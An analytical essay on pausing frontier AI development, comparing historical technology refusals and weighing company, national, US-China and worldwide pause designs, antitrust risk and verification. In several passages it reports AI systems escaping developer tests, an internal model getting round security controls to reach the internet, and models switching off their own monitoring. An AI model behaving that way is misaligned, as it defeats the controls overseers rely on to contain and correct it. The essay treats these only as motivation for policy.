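Refusing a technology can also create the conditions that seem to explain the refusal. Delegates banned gas projectiles in 1899, before most of the stigma against gas weapons had developed, and patents for CFC substitutes surged after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

Refusing a technology can also keep its forgone benefit small. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time the total number built doubles. If that fraction is 20%, an industry that grows from 10 plants to 160 cuts its costs by about 59%, while one that regulators stop at 20 plants cuts them by 20%. Opposition to solar geoengineering has blocked the experiments that could show it is safe, and opponents say that nobody has shown this. Its benefit to any one country may look small partly because nobody has developed it.

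This makes the table a poor guide to which conditions must come first, but it also means a refusal could start with weak scores and strengthen itself. Jeffrey Heninger, the researcher behind AI Impacts' case studies, expects this for AI. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he predicts that a long pause would greatly slow algorithmic progress because money and talented people would move to other industries. That is plausible for commercial research, but less so for a government that keeps a secret team.

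### Six conditions and fifteen outcomes

Six conditions with three possible scores each give 729 combinations, and the table has only fifteen cases whose outcome is known. Chance alone can produce patterns in so few cases. Suppose half of all technologies meet some condition that has no effect on refusal. That condition would be missing from all three failures one time in eight. With six such conditions, there is a 55% chance that at least one would be missing from all three. None of the three failures had fully visible and attributable harm, but this is weak evidence that such harm matters.

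The cases aren't independent either. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered both gas and germ warfare, so the two kinds of weapon share much of their history and are not two fully separate tests. For these reasons, the individual histories, which show the order of events, are better evidence than the totals.

### Whether history favours restraint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that people wrongly treat restraint as radical, and that societies often slow down valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. By her account, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists paused some early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they agreed on guidelines. Many countries have independently done very little to clone or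 genetically alter people.

Grace also thinks the economic pressure to build is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illness was killing roughly 300,000 Americans a year. The delay shows that a very useful invention can go unused for a decade, though it was not a refusal.

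Heninger adds that stopping a technology does not require a police state. After 1978, the United States did not begin and finish another nuclear power station until 2023, because an ordinary regulator kept tightening its rules. The rest of the economy went on growing. He also argues that innovation clusters in a few cities and usually doesn't move abroad when regulators crush it. This is less reassuring for AI, because China already has its own cluster of developers less than a year behind. Heninger notes that most of the evidence is for pauses of about 50 years.

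Critics reply that the refused technologies promised modest gains, often decades away, and that a single error could wipe them out. They argue that a country that adopted powerful AI could grow richer each year and buy more of it, so others would have to follow. In the LessWrong discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one commenter pointed out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, which makes it much harder to persuade politicians to regulate AI than it was with nuclear power. AI sales support this, though developers do not yet make steady profits. Heninger answers that politicians cannot tell promises about AI from the hype around earlier technologies.

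Most of Grace's examples are delays. Biologists, for example, resumed the DNA experiments under guidelines. Her list is good evidence that societies can slow something valuable, but much weaker evidence that they can give it up for decades when rivals expect to gain power from it.

Her strongest argument does not depend on history. Grace questions whether rivals who fear a disaster have to race at all. In her example, building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. She then supposes that any building may destroy everything, at a cost of 10 to each player. If the chance of destruction is p and the rival abstains, building is worth

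9 − 20p

which is positive only when p is below 45%. If the rival builds, abstaining costs 10 and building costs 1 + 10p, so building is better until p reaches 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other.

Grace stresses that the numbers are made up. If the disaster counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the 45% threshold would fall to about 8%, but the 90% threshold would not change, because a player who abstains dies in the rival's disaster anyway. A worse disaster therefore makes a player more willing to abstain if the rival does, but no more willing to abstain alone.

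*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also concludes that a moratorium serves a state's own interest once it expects losing control to do enough harm, and cites polls and summits from 2023 and 2024 as signs that states are moving that way. Leaders' beliefs matter most here, and President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

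Even for nuclear weapons, one of AI's two closest matches in the table, researchers disagree about the lesson. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work on the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to give an international body control of the raw materials for bombs and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Some researchers conclude that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. Others think the proposal widened the range of ideas governments were willing to consider, even though it failed.

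### Where AI differs from the earlier technologies

Refusing CFCs meant changing how people made refrigerators and foam, while refusing frontier AI would affect almost every industry. A general-purpose technology also has more potential defenders, because each new use creates customers who would lose something if the technology were refused.

None of the refused technologies helped develop a better version of itself, but AI systems already write much of the code for their successors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that AI able to do much of AI research could find more efficient algorithms quickly enough to make up for limits on hardware. A pause that left such systems running might therefore lose its effect faster than any earlier ban did.

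According to the same proposal, any actor who built superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. If so, a refusal has to hold without a serious breach. As far as anyone knows, only three of the twelve lasting refusals have done so worldwide: blinding lasers, human cloning and solar geoengineering. They are also the only three that fully met the condition that the forgone benefit be small, which frontier AI does not meet.

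Other differences favour restraint. Cloning a person or growing anthrax doesn't take a giant factory, but the largest AI training runs need data centres that satellites can see. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by a group of researchers, estimates that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. It adds that ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines travel in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and depend on mirrors from a single German company. These requirements make frontier AI easier to restrain than most of the earlier technologies, but more efficient algorithms will reduce that advantage.

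AI developers have also asked for limits, whereas the makers of leaded petrol defended their product for decades. Amodei and Altman agreed in September 2026 that development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The nearest precedent is DuPont, a CFC maker that also wanted rules that bound its rivals. But DuPont had a substitute to sell, while AI developers have nothing that would replace the growth their investors expect.

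## What the scores imply for a pause in AI development

A permanent refusal of frontier AI is unlikely to last while AI doesn't fully meet any of the six conditions. A pause requires a smaller sacrifice, because whoever pauses gets the benefits later instead of never.

Take the government from the earlier example, which values frontier AI at 10, with 4 coming from products and services and 6 from a lead over its rival. At a 5% discount rate, a benefit that arrives two years late loses about a tenth of its value. A two-year pause therefore costs the government about 1 if the rival pauses too. If the rival carries on and takes the lead for good, the government loses 0.4 on the late products plus the whole 6. With p as the chance that the rival carries on, the expected cost of pausing is

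1 + 5.4p

which comes to 3.7 at even odds and about 1.5 if the chance is one in ten. A permanent refusal would cost 10. The delay itself is cheap, and most of the cost comes from not trusting the rival to stop.

A pause also needs a rule for ending it. A fixed date is easy to check, but it arrives whether or not anybody has solved the problem. A condition such as "once developers can control the system" follows the problem more closely, but somebody has to decide when developers have met it, and the companies waiting to restart will want to be the judge. Anthropic acknowledged this in June 2026, when it wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

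AI training could scale up suddenly when a pause ends. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years, but the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.3-fold a year and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year. When the pause ends, developers will have about 5 times the chips and algorithms 9 times as efficient, so they could jump to a run with nearly 50 times the effective compute of today's. Writers on AI policy call this an overhang. The figure is probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, and researchers would improve algorithms more slowly without large runs to learn from. Governments could also make the jump smaller by lifting the limit in steps.

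### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A virologist, Robert Pollack, called to ask what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next year.

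As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. For many experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976.

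The pause lasted seven months and was due to end at a meeting whose date the organisers could set. It also required very little. Few laboratories could do the work, nearly all of them depended on public grants, and nobody sold a product yet. Scientists who deferred an experiment lost some months, but so did their competitors.

Commercial pressure strained the rules almost immediately. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the clones. The guidelines did not bind private companies such as Genentech, founded in 1976. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979, after several years in which nobody had traced an illness to the experiments.

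Asilomar appeals to people who want an AI pause because the scientists there had asked for a pause on their own work, and it worked. But microbiologists already knew how to handle dangerous germs, so the scientists had containment methods to choose from. AI developers have fewer, as became clear when agents escaped OpenAI's tests.

### The gain-of-function pause

In 2011 laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which ended up lasting a year. In 2014 staff at American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu. That October the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked scientists who already had funding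 to stop voluntarily. NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them.

The funding pause was to last until the government adopted a policy for judging such experiments. An advisory board's work and a commissioned risk assessment took until 2016, and the policy came in December 2017, more than three years after the pause began. It required a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal before the government funded it. Over the next few years the panel reviewed only a handful of proposals, and critics complained that the funding agency decided which ones the panel saw.

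In May 2025 Trump signed an order stopping federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House wrote a replacement policy, which was due within 120 days. The order also ended such funding for work in countries including China and Iran. NIH listed more than 40 projects that it might have to suspend. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

Both funding pauses constrained scientists because one funder paid for so much of the work, but laboratories with other funding could continue. AI companies raise their money from customers and investors, so no government has that leverage over them, but the few suppliers of advanced chips do. The exit condition was the weaker part of the design because it depended on officials finishing a document, which could take any length of time, and not on whether the experiments had become safer.

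### Five designs

An AI pause could bind one company, several companies, one country, two countries or the whole world. Wider pauses prevent more harm but need more of the conditions to hold.

| Design | What it needs | Main obstacle in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company alone | A lead longer than the pause | Leads of only three or four months |
| Leading companies jointly | A lawful agreement, and proof that the others have stopped | American antitrust law |
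| One state by law | A government willing to bind its own developers, and a lead over foreign ones | Trump's opposition; a six- to nine-month lead over China |
| United States and China | Checks that both governments trust | No shared chip register and no inspections |
| Worldwide ban on superintelligence only | A testable definition, and nearly every state with enough chips | No agreed definition or test |

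### One company alone

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Keeping the pledge would have hurt Anthropic most when its rivals were closest, which is also when its shareholders and staff would have pressed hardest to break it.

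Companies have paused anyway, though briefly. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) and held back its next generation of models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering a joint slowdown. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got round security controls to reach the internet. Anthropic delayed its next model until at least January 2027 without such an incident, and Amodei described the delay as a precaution.

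Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He bases this on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The delay has little effect because it postpones only pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use the improved methods when pretraining starts.

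Even a complete stop by one company might do little for safety. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting wider public deliberation. The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives another reason for ignoring that letter. He argues that the models of 2023 could not yet deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. He thinks researchers can learn from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

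### Leading companies jointly

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They are not yet asking anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the government.

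American competition law makes a joint pause by AI companies risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the reason for them, including agreements to reduce output. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

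Safety is a doubtful defence against an antitrust claim. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk that falls mostly on people outside the market. But companies that lose an antitrust case pay three times the damages, so their lawyers may advise against testing the defence in court.

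The legal risk grows as the pause becomes more effective. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers on AI governance, have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until they can meet an agreed safety standard. Felstead compares three versions of it:

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute, but nothing holds the companies to it.
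- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still halts another's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court could condemn it outright. The commitments, notices and penalties that would make the pause hold are also the evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of subscriptions. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the evidence consists largely of the July letter and the public replies that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made to the essay on the day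 it appeared. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. As far as the public record shows, no company has slowed down because of an agreement, so the claim looks weak, but the lawsuit shows how quickly a real agreement would reach court.

Antitrust lawyers disagree about the risk. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the long run. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* also quotes John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies chose the wrong words and could have announced joint work on safety protocols, letting any slowdown follow from it. Holland & Knight advises that a court would see an agreement to invest together in safety research, with each company setting its own schedule, very differently from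 an agreement to slow down. Following that advice would reduce companies' legal risk, but they would give up the joint schedule.

Enforcers are reluctant to grant an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning protection for companies that already lead. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any lab with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests as a precedent a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. Similar guidance could cover reports of dangerous behaviour in models, but sharing a warning is much easier to defend than agreeing on when to release a product. Guidance also binds only the agencies, so it would not have prevented the four subscribers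 from suing.

OpenAI's latest proposal relies on an agreement of this kind. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, to be raised as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers could pass each capability threshold only after showing adequate safeguards, and the first question would be whether people can still monitor what a model does. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay does not specify a first limit, a verifier or a penalty, and gives governments no specific role. OpenAI had already suggested in May 2023 that developers could agree to cap how fast frontier capability grows each year, but three and a half years later no company has named a figure.

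### One state by law

A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. It would also bind companies that never wanted to slow down. Zuckerberg, for example, has not endorsed the calls for a slowdown, according to Clubic. He argues that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers won't buy dangerous products.

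In his second essay, Amodei lists five elements of such a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits.

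The speed limit, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, is the part closest to a pause. Lifland estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, the waiting period would provide less than half of the year or two that Amodei wants, and his other measures would have to make up the rest.

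Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. His colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that regulators do not know how to judge a model's future dangers case by case, so their approval could become "a sort of safety-washing". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for its proposals. He complained, according to Common Dreams, that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe.

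The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further. Its Senate sponsor, Bernie Sanders, says that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake instead of easing off. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, but its pause on other advanced development would end when officials finish writing rules, as the 2014 funding pause did. Without further conditions, Congress could lift the pause by passing weak rules, or keep it for years by passing none.

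Since Trump can veto any bill, the only national scheme in operation is voluntary. The White House accord that he and six companies signed in September covers internal controls and outside audits. CNA reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force met on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The accord doesn't limit how fast or how far the companies may go, though its auditors could later help enforce such a limit.

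Many conservatives and economic liberals think a stronger law would mainly protect the leading companies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accuses the companies of wanting a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic's voluntary limits become an advantage only if the state imposes them on its rivals. Small companies would find the fixed costs hardest to bear. An audit that cost $20 million a year could bankrupt a start-up with $30 million in the bank, while Anthropic would earn that much in less than three hours at its third-quarter rate. Exempting small models would solve this only until a start-up approached the frontier and began to threaten the leading companies.

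The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that METR, which Amodei proposed as an evaluator, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. That is a good reason to have a public agency choose the evaluators, but it doesn't show that the risk is invented. CFCs were destroying ozone even though DuPont stood to profit from a ban on them.

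### How much time a national law could buy

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. Let L be the American lead in months, c the speed of Chinese progress as a fraction of the normal American pace, and f the fraction of that pace at which American developers continue under the law. China draws level after

L/(c − f)

months. By then the law has put off American progress by (1 − f) times as long. The table assumes a lead of eight months.

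| Speed of Chinese progress | If American developers stop (f = 0) | If they continue at half speed (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Level after 8 months, 8 months gained | Level after 16 months, 8 months gained |
| 75% | Level after 11 months, 11 months gained | Level after 32 months, 16 months gained |
| 50% | Level after 16 months, 16 months gained | Never level; the gain keeps growing |

If China keeps going at full speed, an American law gains eight months, whether it stops developers or only slows them. If China is also slower, the law gains more time, and slowing developers gains more than stopping them. This supports Amodei's view that export controls should accompany pacing. The Indian Express reports that he also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

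The sum leaves out two effects. An American halt would also slow any Chinese developers who rely on distillation, so the law could gain more time than the table shows. But recursive self-improvement could make falling behind by a few months more harmful. A national law would probably not produce the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks are needed.

### The United States and China

An agreement between two governments fits the first condition best, since their laws could bind nearly every frontier developer. Each would also keep its relative position, so p in the first calculation would be small if both trusted the checks.

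Diplomacy has started with steps less ambitious than a pause. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue. VOA later reported that their leaders had agreed on human control of military superintelligence. None of this limits what either country may train. The hotline could still matter for a pause, because reporting incidents to each other would give the two governments a shared record of the harm and their officials practice in handling sensitive reports.

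Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. The risk is that the talks could take too long. Soviet and American negotiators took two and a half years to reach their first agreement on limiting missiles, in 1972. The New START treaty of 2010 took about one year, but its negotiators had decades of inspections to build on. An American lead of eight months, or even 16 with strict chip controls, leaves little time for a first treaty on a technology that neither side knows how to inspect. A shorter pause, announced with an end date and renewed only if China matched it, would risk less.

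China also has reasons to refuse. A pause would freeze it in second place, and some historians think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan to avoid the same position. A temporary freeze is easier to accept than a permanent one, and concessions might make it easier still. Poorer countries joined the Montreal Protocol once richer ones offered money and extra time. China's obvious request would be access to advanced chips, perhaps in data centres open to inspection. But Amodei wants to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls", which would leave the United States with much less to offer.

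### A worldwide ban on superintelligence only

Campaigners often ask for a narrower prohibition that would leave existing AI alone. This resembles the ban on blinding lasers, which let armies keep the lasers they already used. Customers would lose nothing they have today, and developers could keep improving their products up to the prohibited level. But governments that hope for military dominance would still have to give up what they want most.

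Nobody has yet defined the AI to be banned in a way that an inspector could use. The Sanders–Casar bill refers to AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, Casar to AI "too powerful for humans to control", and Altman and Brockman to systems vastly beyond human understanding. A model might meet one of these definitions years before another. They also all describe the finished system, but a worldwide ban has to stop a developer before it finishes. In practice, inspectors would have to enforce a stricter limit on something they can measure beforehand, most likely compute, and tighten it as algorithms improved.

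A limit that kept up with better algorithms would gradually turn the narrow ban into a broad one. At first it would affect only a few companies, but in time it would cover many people who had never intended to build superintelligence. A ban of this kind might therefore last only until someone found a better way to recognise dangerous systems. Altman and Brockman also expect the limits to change, but only upwards.

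### Amodei's case against pausing, and the replies

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely.

The first reason is a strong argument against an American pause that China ignores, but a much weaker one against a verified pause that binds both countries. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. In June Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Together, the two statements suggest that the company objects mostly to pausing alone or for a long time, but Amodei has not said so. Mowshowitz also thinks that the United States is further ahead than Amodei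 allows and could manage the Chinese competition.

The second reason depends on the length of the pause. If a pause delays a cure for a disease by two years, people will die in that time whom the cure could have saved. Supporters of a pause should count those deaths as a serious harm. They are a reason to keep a pause short and give it a clear purpose, but they don't show that every pause is a mistake. Bostrom, who gives these deaths more weight than most, still favours a delay of some years on many of his assumptions.

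The third reason matters most. If Amodei is right that careful companies can make the risks very small with a year or two of extra work, pacing is enough. If the problem takes many years, as Lifland expects, slowing down a little would delay a disaster more than it would make one less likely. Häggström compares the industry to a car in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the first essay, he thought Amodei was offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, and after the second he revised the 50 to 85. The comparison holds only if the edge is close and the driver can avoid it only by stopping. Amodei thinks developers can learn to detect the dangers while they continue their work.

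If today's models already contain as much for safety researchers to study as he argues, researchers could keep working on them for a long time without any new ones. However, some of the failures that matter may appear only in more capable systems, as the escapes in 2026 did, and a long halt would keep researchers from seeing them. A pause that stopped capability research but allowed small, closely guarded experiments on new systems would address this, though it would make violations harder to recognise.

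Some people who want a slowdown also fear a badly designed one. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the July letter but warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that a slowdown works only if it is international and that a badly implemented one can make things worse. If careful companies stopped and careless ones did not, the careless ones would lead the field when the pause ended.

### Which scores policy could raise, and in what order

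Governments should probably start with better checks on whether a rival has paused. In the first calculation, the loss from pausing falls from 3.7 to about 1.5 when the chance that the rival carries on falls from one half to one tenth. Better checks also make penalties more effective, so they improve both sides of the inequality. The United States could begin a chip register without China's agreement. It could introduce compulsory incident reports at the same time, which cost little, would make harm easier to see and trace, and have support in both American parties. Neither measure slows AI development, so each is worth having even if no pause follows.

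Keeping the number of capable actors small is nearly as urgent, because this score will get worse once Huawei or another maker can sell competitive chips in large numbers. Governments could tighten controls on chipmaking machines, require developers to protect their models from theft, and decide in advance which models are too dangerous to publish with open weights. But tighter controls would make China less willing to cooperate on inspections, so it might be better to withhold some chip sales now and offer them in a later agreement than to rule them out for good.

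The next step would be a statute that let a public agency halt training above a compute limit, lower that limit as algorithms improved, and set waiting periods. Each company would give up less, because its American rivals would have to stop too. Congress could set the exit condition before the pause starts. For instance, a six-month halt could end automatically unless the agency publishes evidence that a named problem, such as models switching off their own monitoring, remains unsolved. The Asilomar organisers had a target date, unlike the officials who paused virus research in 2014. The statute would need a different president or a large majority in Congress, so it is unlikely before 2029 unless an accident changes minds.

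AI scores worst on forgone benefit, and an agreement with China would do most to lower it, but that agreement depends on the earlier steps. Negotiators could first seek a short, reciprocal pause in the largest training runs, which satellites and chip records could help verify. Each side could then see the other comply before making a larger commitment.

Substitutes should get funding early, although their benefits would come late. Public funders could support narrow systems for medicine and science, which would preserve some of AI's benefits during a pause. They could also support designs such as Scientist AI that companies have less reason to fund. CFC makers resumed their search for replacements only when they expected a ban, so a credible law might raise the substitutes score more than a grant would.

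Governments have less control over taboo than over the other conditions. The stigma on poison gas grew after the first ban on gas shells, so a law against one narrow act, such as letting a model build its successor with no human involved, might give people something definite to condemn. A taboo would probably take many years to form, and governments that waited for one would pause too late.
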